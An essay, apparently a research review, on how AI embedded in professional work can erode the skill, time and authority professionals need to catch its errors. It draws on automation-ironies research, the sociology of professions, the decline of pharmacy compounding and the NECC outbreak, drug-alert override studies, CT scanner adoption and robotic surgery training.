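# How AI that becomes background infrastructure affects professionals' capacity to oversee it

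## The argument and the terms it uses

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers now use AI to read scans, sort documents, flag suspicious transactions or write first drafts. A qualified person often still approves the result and is responsible for it. That person needs *oversight capacity*, meaning the skill, time, information and authority to detect and correct the system's errors. People have long worried that automation undermines this capacity, because those who stop doing a job may lose the ability to judge whether a machine has done it well. The worry is greatest for *infrastructural AI*, which is AI so built into ordinary work that its users notice it mainly when it fails.

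Sociologists of the professions, engineering psychologists and information systems researchers each studied part of this problem, mostly decades before modern AI. Together, their work forms a five-step argument.

1. An AI system takes over a task that a professional used to do.
2. Doing the task was also practice. It built and maintained the skill needed to tell good output from bad.
3. Without the practice, the skill fades in people who had it (*skill erosion*), and newcomers never acquire it (*never-skilling*).
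4. The professional still signs, so clients, employers and courts go on treating the output as checked.
5. Errors that the professional would once have caught now pass.

Evidence for one step is often poor evidence for another. Usage logs and staffing records bear on step 1. Step 2 needs research on how people learn a trade. Reading thousands of ordinary scans may teach a radiologist to spot a bad machine reading, or checking may be a separate skill that a school could teach directly. To test step 3, researchers have to measure how well people work without the system, ideally by comparing the same people before and after its arrival, or trainees who learned with it against trainees who learned without it. An outage is a crude version of that test, but it shows whether people can still do the work, and checking someone else's work is a different task. Statutes, court rulings and disciplinary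 cases settle step 4. Step 5 depends on the *catch rate*, the share of a system's errors that the human reviewer detects and corrects. Computing it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so researchers have to plant errors or re-examine a sample of finished work.

A low catch rate does not establish step 3, because skilled reviewers can also miss errors. They may have only forty seconds per case or no access to the underlying data. They may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, which also affects experts who are still in practice. To attribute missed errors to lost practice, a study has to compare reviewers who stopped doing the task with reviewers who kept doing it.

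Professionals can lose the authority to oversee a system while keeping the skill to do so. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2026), a field study of experts who work with predictive AI, describes people who lose the power to overrule the system's decisions but still have to present them to clients. Such a person may become what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The opposite outcome is *accountability diffusion*, where responsibility spreads across so many parties that nobody can hold any of them accountable for a failure.

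### When a tool becomes infrastructure

The first step says that a system "takes over" a task, which is more than people having access to it. The standard account of the difference comes from Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*. They rejected the picture of infrastructure as a kind of thing, like rails under a train, and defined it by its relation to somebody's work. A cook treats the water supply as a given part of making dinner. For a plumber the same pipes are the object of the job. They therefore asked *when* something is an infrastructure, and listed eight properties that mark the moment:

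- It sits inside other structures and technologies.
- It supports each task without anyone having to set it up afresh.
- It reaches beyond a single event or site.
- Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they become members of the group.
- It shapes the group's conventions and takes shape from them.
- It plugs into other tools through standards.
- It grows on an installed base and inherits that base's limits.
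- It becomes visible when it breaks.

Star and Ruhleder's own case was a failure. The Worm Community System was software for about 1,400 biologists who studied a nematode worm. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and interviewed or observed more than 100 scientists. Most praised the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many turned to the early World Wide Web. Favourable reviews from pilot users are therefore weak evidence of step 1. A better sign is that people have stopped planning for the tool to be unavailable.

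Two of the eight properties matter most for oversight. The property about newcomers can lead to never-skilling, because a trainee who first meets the system as an established part of the job has no earlier way of working to fall back on. The last property, visibility on breakdown, is less reassuring for AI than for other infrastructure. Star and Ruhleder's examples are a server that goes down, a bridge that washes out and a power blackout, all of which stop the work, whereas a wrong answer in the usual format does not. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accountant whose software picks out suspicious transactions. The accountant can see which transactions it picked, but not why, or which others fell just short of selection, and so has no visible sign when the software misses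 one.

The example of the cook and the plumber also suggests that other people may keep the capacity to oversee an AI system even if the professional who signs off on the work loses it. A system that has become background for a doctor is still what its testers and maintainers work on.

### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

The classic statement of steps 2 and 3 is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It describes how designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can. Operators then keep an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, and must also monitor the automated part and take over when it goes wrong.

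Bainbridge argues that this arrangement leaves operators poorly prepared to intervene. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced operator again. That person must step in when something unusual has happened, which is when the job demands more skill than average. Knowledge is also harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Under manual control, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to develop it, but an operator who has only been monitoring and must suddenly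 intervene does not have it.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. If that is right, the harm appears late, when operators who lack them take over, so a study of AI will understate it if all its reviewers trained before the system was introduced.

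One of Bainbridge's ironies is that engineers install a computer because it decides faster, and on more dimensions, than a person can, so no person can check in real time whether it is following its rules. A person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Where this holds, refresher training will not restore the catch rate, because even a reviewer in perfect practice would miss the errors. A poor catch rate may also have been poor from the first day.

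The paper is a review and an argument, with no experiment of its own. To show that manual skill fades, it cites differences between experienced and inexperienced operators and infers that an unpractised veteran comes to resemble a beginner. This is plausible, but it is not a measurement of decline. The studies it reports on computer assistance had mixed results. In one, assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. In another, people controlled a single process variable better by hand, while an autopilot gave better results in a more complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge also concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer with an afternoon to read a brief is in a much better position than an operator with ten seconds, so the point about the running picture applies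 poorly to desk work, although the points about practice and feedback apply well.

Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators if managers would not take that suggestion seriously. She also recommended alarms for rare events, and computers that work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. In her view, automatic systems "should fail obviously". The most successful systems, which hardly ever need intervention, may need the largest spending on operator training, and employers could understandably resist that expense.

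### Deskilling is something else

Writers on AI often call all of this "deskilling", a term that goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of work in the twentieth century, and that had a different meaning there. Elwell, in *Harry Braverman on the Detailed Division of Labor*, describes deskilling in Braverman's sense as a systematic effort to raise profit by controlling and coordinating the workforce. Managers separate planning from execution, keep the planning, and leave workers with simpler, more closely controlled jobs. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*, a retrospective on the book, says Braverman saw a general movement towards the degradation of both skill and worker control. His account was less crude than the popular version, since he thought it too simple to say that capitalism pushes workers in a straight line towards ever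 more menial tasks, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out. Critics added that managers can sometimes make more profit by giving workers more autonomy and new skills.

Deskilling in this sense is a change to the job, whereas skill erosion is a change in the person doing it, and either can happen without the other. Radiologists may get worse at reading scans unaided even if their hospital still hires fully qualified people at full pay and has no plan to cheapen their work. A firm may split a job into routine tasks while its staff remain able to do the whole job. A memo about labour costs therefore supports a claim of deskilling but is not evidence that anyone's skill has faded. Similarly, remedies for deskilling such as better pay and a stronger union do not by themselves give anyone the practice needed to keep a skill.

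### Who controls the work

Step 4 assumes that the professional keeps formal control over work that a machine largely does. The terms for describing that control come from the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), which divides professional work into three acts. In *diagnosis*, the professional classifies a client's problem in the profession's own terms. In *treatment*, the professional prescribes what to do. *Inference* is the reasoning that connects them when the connection is not obvious, and it is the most distinctively professional of the three. When the step from problem to remedy becomes routine, others can take it over. A review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, cites his example of library cataloguing. Librarians codified this once esoteric practice, and it then passed to clerical staff.

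Earlier machine learning mostly affected diagnosis, for example by marking clause types in a set of contracts. Generative systems also write the advice, so they appear able to engage in the interpretive and advisory functions of professionals, as Faulconbridge and colleagues observe. Step 1 therefore covers inference.

*Jurisdiction* is Abbott's term for a profession's recognised claim to control a kind of work. Professions press such claims before the law, before public opinion and in the workplace, and they compete for them. Abbott described six kinds of settlement:

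- One profession holds full jurisdiction.
- One profession works under another, as nurses have under doctors.
- Two professions divide the work into interdependent parts.
- One profession keeps a right to advise on work that another does.
- One profession controls the knowledge while others share the practice.
- Professions split the work by type of client.

Software cannot hold a jurisdiction, but the companies and specialists that build it can compete for one. A profession that signs what a machine produces has something like the second settlement, with the machine as the subordinate. Abbott's earlier work gives grounds to doubt that the profession is really in control. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a study of lawyers in England and the United States, Abbott noted that American lawyers had signed formal treaties with bankers, estate agents, accountants and others that had little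 to do with what happened in workplaces. He also quoted a president of the English Law Society who complained in 1892 that the City of London's commercial disputes had practically left the High Court for private arbitration. Abbott found little sign of any fight over it. A profession can lose work without a conflict that anyone would record, and one would expect it to lose work to infrastructure in the same way.

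### Expertise in an elite

A profession as a whole may keep a skill that its ordinary practitioners have lost. Eliot Freidson, the leading sociologist of American medicine in the 1970s and 1980s, developed this possibility in answer to critics who thought that doctors were in decline. One of them, Marie Haug, argued that computerised knowledge would break the doctors' monopoly. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) quotes Freidson's reply that members of the profession decide what the computer stores and how, and that they alone can interpret it well. Freidson answered the charge that doctors were becoming ordinary employees by arguing that their orders came from other doctors, so the profession kept its autonomy even though individual doctors were losing theirs.

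The drawback was that the profession divided into a knowledge elite that sets the standards, an administrative elite that supervises, and a rank and file that follows. *Theories at the Crossroads* (Hafferty, 1988) reports that Freidson worried this could lead to a "deep split" between rule setters and rule followers, in which practitioners would stop regarding their administrators as real doctors.

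Practice became concentrated in this way in English trauma care, without any AI. *The contingencies of medical restratification across inter-organisational care networks* describes how a region of about three million people moved the treatment of life-threatening injuries from local hospitals to a specialist centre, drawing on more than 200 hours of observation and interviews with 82 people. Some doctors at the centre gained "super-specialist" roles, while doctors in the district hospitals saw fewer major cases and lost work, skills and status. The study was about hierarchy and did not test anyone's clinical performance, so it is weaker evidence about skills than about status. Policymakers had created such networks because research suggested that concentrating specialist care improves patients' outcomes, so a service can improve overall even as some of its doctors lose skills.

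Freidson's picture is a real objection to inferring, in the five-step argument, that the profession has lost a skill because practitioners have lost it. The objection holds only under two conditions. First, the elite must keep practising, since, as Bainbridge noted, a supervisor who neither reviews the relevant knowledge nor practises the skill cannot take over either. Wolinsky similarly proposed testing whether doctors who become administrators give up medical practice fully and permanently. Second, the elite must be the group that controls the technology. Hafferty suggested checking this directly, by finding out what part doctors play in building and interpreting medical databases. If a vendor's engineers do that work instead, Freidson's reply to Haug fails.

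Even when both conditions hold, the elite's expertise can reduce the number of errors the system makes, through testing and better standards. It does much less to raise the share of the remaining errors that the signer catches, because the elite does not read the individual files the signer handles.

### Expertise between people

Bainbridge located skill in the operator's hands and memory. In *Relational Expertise*, Pakarinen and Huising (2025) object to treating expertise this way, as something a person or machine possesses. They conclude from a synthesis of field studies that people generate, apply and recognise expertise in their relations with each other. Their summary on the *Journal of Management Studies* website, *What AI Can’t Know?*, gives examples. A lawyer needs to know how to navigate the courts as well as what the law is. Weather scientists tailor forecasts to how clients will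 use them. Patients trust a family doctor partly because the doctor is licensed. Much of this never enters a training dataset, and somebody has to translate a system's advice before a client can use it. Pakarinen and Huising therefore doubt predictions that AI will replace professions, and they want professions to lead in bringing the technology into their work.

If the relational view is right, a test of one person working alone measures only part of what catches errors. A doctor whose unaided reading has slipped may still stop a bad recommendation because a nurse remarks that the patient does not look that ill. Lovett makes a related case about expertise that software engineers share. But working relationships need upkeep too. When a junior asks the system instead of a senior colleague, the answer no longer comes from a person the junior knows, and the senior loses a chance to notice what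 the junior has not understood. People may also go on recognising a professional's expertise after it has faded, because a licence looks the same after ten years without practice. The relational view therefore changes what researchers should measure in step 3, but does not settle whether they will find a decline.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. An accountancy firm uses an AI system to draft 1,000 tax returns a month, and an accountant reviews each draft before signing it. Let *e* be the system's error rate and *c* the accountant's catch rate. The share of returns that go out wrong is

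*e*(1 − *c*)

If *e* is 4%, the system makes 40 faulty drafts in every 1,000. Accountants in good practice catch 75% of them, so 10 get through, or 1% of all returns. Some years later they catch only 25%, so 30 get through, or 3%. That is three times as many errors, but the same accountants got 10% of returns wrong when they prepared them by hand, so clients are still much better off than before the system arrived. On these numbers, the accountants' skills have eroded, but the firm is right to keep the software.

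Then a faulty update raises *e* to 20%.

| System's error rate | Errors passed at a 75% catch rate | Errors passed at a 25% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (normal) | 1% | 3% |
| 20% (faulty update) | 5% | 15% |

With the old catch rate, the firm's error rate after the bad update would have been half that of manual work, but with the new one it is higher than that of manual work. The firm breaks even with manual work when *e*(1 − *c*) equals 10%, which means a system error rate *e* of 40% for the practised accountant and about 13% for the unpractised one. Switching the system off may not help much either, because the 10% figure was for people who prepared returns every day.

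Long-run averages hide most of this. If the faulty version runs for a fraction *p* of the time, the firm with unpractised accountants has an average error rate of (3 + 12*p*)%, which reaches the manual rate of 10% only when the fault is present 58% of the time. The case for concern is that the errors arrive together, with 150 wrong returns in one month at this firm and the same number at every other firm that installed the update.

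The formula holds *c* fixed when *e* changes, although many bad drafts might make an accountant suspicious and raise the catch rate, and unfamiliar kinds of error might lower it. It also ignores reviewers who introduce errors into correct drafts. If *f* is the share of correct drafts that the accountant spoils, the total error rate becomes *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. At the normal error rate of 4%, an accountant who catches 75% of errors but spoils 2% of correct drafts gets 2.9% of returns wrong. One who catches only 25% of errors but spoils no correct drafts gets 3% wrong. A study that reports only how many errors reviewers caught could rank the first accountant far above the second, even though their final error rates are almost the same.

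## Pharmacists after drug manufacture moved to factories

In the 1930s most American prescriptions listed substances and amounts, which a pharmacist combined by hand, a job known as compounding. By the 1970s nearly all prescriptions named a factory-made product, and the pharmacist counted tablets into a bottle. This change came long before AI, so we have several decades of evidence on what followed when a profession handed its central skill to a system that others ran.

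The share of prescriptions that needed compounding skills fell from 75% in the 1930s to 25% in 1950, 4% in 1962 and less than 1% in 1973, according to *The Professions in Theory and History* (Savage, 1994), an economic study of pharmacy. *Towards a Greater Professional Standing* (Urick and Meggs, 2019), a history of community pharmacy, gives almost the same figures. The 1930s figure is less certain, since *Pharmacy Compounding Is Flourishing Once Again* (Pharmacy Times, 2005) puts the share at about 60% for the 1930s and 1940s together. Pharmacists did not lose income as compounding declined. In 1931 fewer than 1% of pharmacies earned half their revenue from prescriptions, but 25% did by 1962, because doctors were prescribing far more drugs.

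Savage argues that the core task of pharmacy was always to certify the strength and purity of medicines, and that compounding was one of several jobs bundled with it. In the 1840s the pharmacist Ewen McIntyre discovered that a shipment of calcium carbonate from England was actually calcium sulfate. Congress then required inspection of imported drugs, but the inspectors lacked a pharmacist's training and could not test them. This fits the second step of the argument, that doing the work also builds the skill to judge it.

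There is less evidence that the skill faded. Savage writes that practitioners quickly lose a routine they stop using and that a profession may never recover it, but this claim rests on economic theory, and Savage did not test any pharmacists. The evidence on newcomers is somewhat better. *Instruction on compounded sterile preparations at U.S. schools of pharmacy* reports a survey of 53 schools. Only 13% thought their students had adequate training in sterile compounding before graduation, only 70% required each student to compound alone, and 89% believed that full competence came only with practice on the job. These results are consistent with never-skilling, but they reflect the schools' opinions of their students, and sterile products such as injections are only part of what pharmacists used to make.

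### Why most of the loss did no harm

For a time, pharmacists could no longer check medicines properly, and nobody else did. In the early 1900s manufacturers sold patent medicines with secret formulas that they changed at will, and pharmacies increasingly lacked the equipment to test what was in them. Pharmacists' associations asked for labels that listed every ingredient and its amount. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 gave them much less, mainly penalties for false labels.

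In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved a sulfa drug, an early antibacterial, in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol. About 100 people died, many of them children. Savage explains that selling a dangerous, untested medicine did not break the 1906 law. Officials could punish the company only because it had called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for mixtures containing alcohol. Better compounding skills would probably not have helped pharmacists save anyone, because the medicine arrived ready-made and few pharmacies could analyse it.

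A 1938 law required manufacturers to prove the claims on their labels and made them liable if the specified dose caused injury. Manufacturers today must also register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), obtain its approval for new drugs, follow its manufacturing standards and submit to inspection. Pharmacists still had to store drugs properly and keep adulterated ones out of stock, but they no longer had to vouch for the chemistry of each tablet.

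Pharmacy departs from the five-step argument at the fourth step, in which the professional still signs for work that a machine has done. In pharmacy, legal responsibility for making the drug moved to the manufacturer, which had the laboratories to test it, and a regulator checked the manufacturer. The pharmacist's lost skill was therefore no longer the patient's main protection. Savage does not compare injuries from handmade and factory-made medicines, so the argument that the loss did little harm rests only on how the new system worked.

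### The New England Compounding Center

Compounding survived on a small scale, for example for patients who were allergic to an ingredient in the factory product or could not swallow pills. *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), cites an industry estimate that compounded drugs made up 1 to 3% of the prescription drug market. About 26,000 community pharmacies did some compounding and about 7,500 specialised in it. Some of these businesses had grown until they operated much like factories, without coming under the rules for factories.

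In September 2012 health officials began investigating an outbreak of fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They traced it to contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy that had shipped about 17,000 vials to 23 states. *Fungal infections associated with contaminated methylprednisolone injections* counts 13,534 people who may have been exposed, and 749 infections and 61 deaths by July 2013. McCotter, Smith and colleagues later raised the number of cases to 753 in *Update on Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections*. The Department of Justice's *New England Compounding Center Pharmacist Sentenced for Role in Nationwide Fungal Meningitis* (2018) gives higher totals of 793 infections and 64 deaths, and CBS News' *Former Massachusetts Pharmacist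 In Meningitis Outbreak Gets More Prison Time* reports more than 100 deaths. The median time from last injection to diagnosis was 47 days, so a clinic could keep using contaminated vials for weeks before any patient's illness alerted it to the problem.

The Congressional Research Service's *Compounded Drugs* notes that NECC described itself as a compounding pharmacy, not a manufacturer. The label mattered because state boards oversaw pharmacies while the FDA oversaw manufacturers. GAO found that officials and pharmacy organisations agreed about the easy cases, but not about a pharmacy that made large batches without prescriptions and sold them across state lines.

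Court rulings added to the confusion. A 1997 law had exempted drugs compounded for individual patients from some FDA requirements, on conditions that included a ban on advertising them. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban but did not decide whether the rest of the law survived. Two federal appeals courts disagreed on that question, so the FDA's powers varied by region. Some compounders refused to let FDA inspectors in. From 2002 to 2012, compounders accounted for 11 of the 25 inspection warrants the FDA obtained across all the products it regulates.

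Some compounders also chose to register with the FDA as manufacturers and advertised themselves as "FDA-registered". Registration did not mean that the FDA had inspected them or approved their drugs, but buyers could easily think so. The association of state pharmacy boards told GAO that some of these firms also escaped state oversight because the states assumed that the FDA was watching them, an example of accountability diffusion among the overseers.

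The dispute continued after the outbreak. House Republicans blamed the FDA, which had inspected NECC in 2002, warned it by letter in 2006 and received complaints about it until 2012, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. House Democrats surveyed officials in all 50 states and criticised the state regulators. Responsibility inside the company was much clearer. A jury convicted the owner, Barry Cadden, of racketeering and fraud, and a judge eventually sentenced him to 174 months in prison, the Department of Justice reported. The supervisory pharmacist, Glenn Chin, received 126 months. Neither man was a moral crumple zone, because both had real control over the work.

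The fraud convictions also make NECC a poor example of skill erosion, because they point to dishonesty more than to forgotten technique. Its customers' position is closer to the concern about AI. In a federal survey that GAO cites, 92% of hospitals used compounded sterile products, and 77% bought some from outside pharmacies. One reason hospitals gave was that products with a long shelf life need equipment and testing that hospitals may not have on site. Yet in a survey of pharmacists and technicians reported by Infection Control Today, 79% said the hospital pharmacy buying such products was responsible for investigating the supplier. Some hospital pharmacies were therefore responsible for checking work they were not equipped to do themselves.

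Congress responded in 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which created a class of "outsourcing facilities" that may make drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions if they accept FDA inspection and manufacturing standards. Traditional compounding pharmacies stayed mainly under state boards but may not make sterile stock for doctors' offices. States took several years to catch up. Pew Charitable Trusts' *National Assessment of State Oversight of Sterile Drug Compounding* (2016) found that 21 of 43 responding states required full compliance with the main quality standard for sterile compounding. Pew's *States' Progress on Drug Compounding Oversight Strengthens National Framework* (2018) reported that 39 states and the District of Columbia were in line with the federal ban on sterile office stock. Congress had extended factory-style oversight to the pharmacies that worked most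 like factories, without trying to restore the old skill across the profession.

### A new task for pharmacists

After compounding declined, pharmacists were still highly trained, but their job looked like shopkeeping. Sociologists took this as a sign that pharmacy was not quite a profession. The standard phrase comes from Norman Denzin and Curtis Mettlin's 1968 essay, reprinted as Denzin (2008), *Incomplete professionalization*. They argued that pharmacists had acquired some of the marks of a profession but had never gained control over the drug itself. Other labels in use by 1976 included "marginal profession" and "quasiprofession", according to a pharmacist's Harvey Whitney Award lecture (*1976 Award Recipient*). These labels were judgements about status, and a low-status group can still be good at catching errors.

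*Reprofessionalization in pharmacy* (Birenbaum, 1982) describes how pharmacists responded by forming new organisations, raising training standards and seeking responsibility for patients' treatment. In Abbott's terms, they were claiming a new jurisdiction, and to do so they had to reverse their own rules. The American Pharmaceutical Association's 1922 code of ethics told pharmacists never to discuss the effects of a prescription with the customer, and even in the 1950s, labels often left out the drug's name. The 1969 code made the patient's health and safety the pharmacist's first concern.

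The new work became known as clinical pharmacy. In the 1960s, staff from the University of California, San Francisco opened a small pharmacy inside a hospital, in an experiment called the Ninth Floor Project. Its pharmacists prepared doses for specific orders, took over the mixing of intravenous drugs from nurses and answered clinical questions. In 1990, Charles Hepler and Linda Strand gave the movement a broader aim, *pharmaceutical care*. They defined it as providing drug treatment responsibly to achieve specific results that improve the patient's life, such as curing a disease, relieving its symptoms or preventing it. By 2005, all pharmacy schools had moved to a six-year doctorate.

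Practice changed more slowly than training. Urick and Meggs cite a 2004 survey in which only 5 to 10% of community pharmacists said their pharmacy offered medication therapy management, the paid version of pharmaceutical care. *Learn Today–Apply Tomorrow*, a description of a pharmacist training programme, points out that payment and workflow were still organised around supplying products. In a lecture published as the Harvey Whitney Award's *2010 Award Recipient*, Hepler called a fully clinical profession a "30-year-old dream" and said pharmacists owed society this care partly because people believed they were already providing it. In the fourth step too, patients may rely on a check that nobody is making.

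### Checking prescriptions with software

Pharmacists almost everywhere did take on one checking task, looking for errors and dangerous combinations in doctors' prescriptions. Computers began helping with this in the 1970s. Today hospital and pharmacy software compares each new drug with the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them may interact badly. A doctor or pharmacist can override the alert.

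In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Most of this research is about prescribers, but pharmacists override alerts too. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 serious alerts that doctors and pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah overrode in four months of 2020.

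An override is often the right decision. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system were correct in content, but that many did not matter for the patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies. With about 800 overrides per 1,000 alerts, that could mean 26 mistakes or more than 700, so one can infer almost nothing about safety from an override rate alone.

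Even when alerts change what doctors prescribe, patients may not benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with a total of 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions (odds ratio for harm 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The trials therefore do not rule out either a useful benefit or some harm.

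How the software presents a warning strongly affects whether the prescription is stopped. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system that sorts problems into three levels before the drug reaches the patient. The hospital stopped 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory-level alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. Reminders made up 42% of the roughly 124,000 alerts. The study recommends that pharmacists adjust the levels themselves, with known contraindications at the top and low-risk problems at the bottom. Choosing the levels is also a form of oversight, because a serious problem classed as a reminder would probably get through.

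Interaction alerts generally come from databases of known problems, so these studies are better evidence of how people respond to frequent warnings than of how well AI can verify a prescription. The high override rates show that clinicians are not simply obeying the software. But automation bias could still affect prescriptions that trigger no alert, if pharmacists assume that no alert means the combination is safe. Override studies cannot detect this because they only examine prescriptions that triggered alerts. A better test would give pharmacists prescriptions with dangerous interactions that are missing from the database, and compare pharmacists who have always worked with alerts to those who learned to check without them.

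## CT scanners, surgical robots and AI treatment planning in hospitals

Pharmacists lost compounding to factories outside the profession, but a new hospital machine usually arrives among the people whose work it changes, and they have to settle who will run it and who will learn from it. Researchers have studied this with CT scanners, surgical robots and, most recently, AI that plans radiation treatment. The scanners and robots in these studies did not make medical judgements for a doctor to check, so the older studies are evidence about how people gain and lose skill around a machine, not about how often doctors catch its errors.

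### One scanner, two hospitals

The sociologist Stephen Barley observed the arrival of computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body, at two Massachusetts hospitals he called Suburban and Urban. He shadowed the radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and the technologists, who operate the machines, starting before the scanners were in use and continuing for 37 weeks afterwards. He sorted the conversations he heard into recurring patterns and tracked how many of the decisions about running the scanner came from the doctors, as a share of the total. He published the study in 1986. Black, Carlile and Repenning later reworked his account in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004) to explain why the two hospitals diverged.

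Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who did not. The radiologist told the technologists what he wanted from a scan and often explained why, including what disease would look like in the image. By the end of the third week, he was giving them more discretion and they were solving problems together.

Then five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. The technologists now knew more than most of the radiologists about the machine, and sometimes about the images too. They tried to teach the radiologists without appearing to, and some radiologists asked them outright whether a scan showed disease. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job," one technologist said nervously. The radiologists worried about making a serious mistake, became hostile, and blamed the technologists for equipment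 problems. Eventually the radiologists retreated to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions alone.

Urban started with two radiologists who knew CT and eight technologists who did not. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted them, and often took over the controls. The technologists could not see the logic behind the orders, so they kept asking for instructions, and this convinced the radiologists that they were not trying. After four weeks the radiologists stayed away to make the technologists more independent. The technologists followed them to their office with questions, and about two weeks later the radiologists came back. In the fifteenth week, the hospital moved out the four technologists the doctors considered least competent, and inexperienced radiologists joined the rotation. The radiologists and technologists then asked each other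 for help.

| Hospital and period | Radiologists who knew CT | Technologists who knew CT | Who ran the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban, weeks 1–3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | Both, with growing discretion for technologists |
| Suburban, from week 4 | 1 of 6 | At least 2 of 4 | Mostly technologists, alone |
| Urban, weeks 1–15 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 at the start | Mostly radiologists |
| Urban, after week 15 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Both, with radiologists in the room |

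Black and colleagues explain the different starts with a simple model in which doctors know a share *D* of the scanning procedures and technologists know a share *T*. Technologists carry out every procedure they know, and doctors carry out the share that only they know, *D*(1 − *T*). Nobody has mastered the remaining share, (1 − *D*)(1 − *T*), and doctors take on more of these procedures the more they know relative to the technologists. Since people learn by doing, a small early difference grows.

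In the model, doctors at both hospitals start out knowing 50% of procedures (*D*), while technologists know 30% at Suburban and 10% at Urban (*T*). Urban's doctors are therefore the only ones who know how to do 45% of procedures, compared with 35% for Suburban's doctors, and they also get a larger share of the procedures nobody knows. Over 260 simulated days, Suburban's technologists come to dominate the scanning, while Urban's learn almost nothing. Black and colleagues inferred the starting values from the staffing and built the model from Barley's own account, so its match with what he observed shows that the explanation is coherent but does not test it independently.

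Black and colleagues use a second kind of knowledge, the ability to interpret scans, to explain why the radiologists left the room at Suburban, since knowledge of the machine does not explain it. Suburban's technologists had learned some interpretation from a radiologist who gave reasons for his instructions, and new radiologists felt exposed beside them. Urban's technologists had mostly received orders without reasons. This may be why inexperienced doctors could later work with them without the same embarrassment, although Barley's study covers only one hospital of each kind.

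The radiologists at Suburban kept all their formal authority. They still made the diagnoses and could enter the scanning room whenever they liked, but they lost practical control over how the scans were made because exercising it revealed how little they knew. Leonardi and Barley (2010), in *What's Under Construction Here?*, add that the American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, had long kept technologists from learning to recognise disease in images. That worked for older equipment, which technologists could operate without interpreting anything, but CT technologists had to interpret images as they appeared to produce a useful scan. In Abbott's terms, radiologists kept their formal jurisdiction while the technologists' share of the work expanded.

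Suburban's new radiologists had never known CT, and by leaving the room they gave up the practice that would have taught them, so the case is not an example of skill erosion. The technologists in the next room did know CT and could in principle have helped a doctor who misread a scan, but embarrassment made the two less likely to discuss it. Barley collected no data on the quality of the diagnoses, so nobody knows whether Suburban missed more disease than Urban.

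### Surgical robots and the resident's hands

For most of the twentieth century, surgeons in training, called residents in the United States, learned by operating beside a senior surgeon. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident at an open prostate operation. She and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient, and she leads while he guides her. Six months later, she attends the same kind of operation, this time done with a robot. The senior surgeon controls all the robot's arms from a console about 15 feet away, so he can do the whole procedure himself, and he largely does. He knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. If he gives her control and she slips up, he can take it back by tapping a touch screen.

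In that example the resident is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours, or about 6% of the time. Beane told UC Santa Barbara's news office that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with robots. Both numbers are rough, since one comes from an illustrative case and the other is a researcher's summary remark, but the loss of practice is too large for imprecision to explain. It also affects a lot of surgery, because US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, up 73% from 2012.

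Watching is a poorer substitute for operating in robotic surgery than in open surgery, where a resident can see the senior surgeon's hands. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* reports that residents can't see the surgeon's movements at the console, such as repositioning the hand controls or pressing a pedal to switch arms, so they see only what the robot's arms do and have to work out for themselves which movements produced it.

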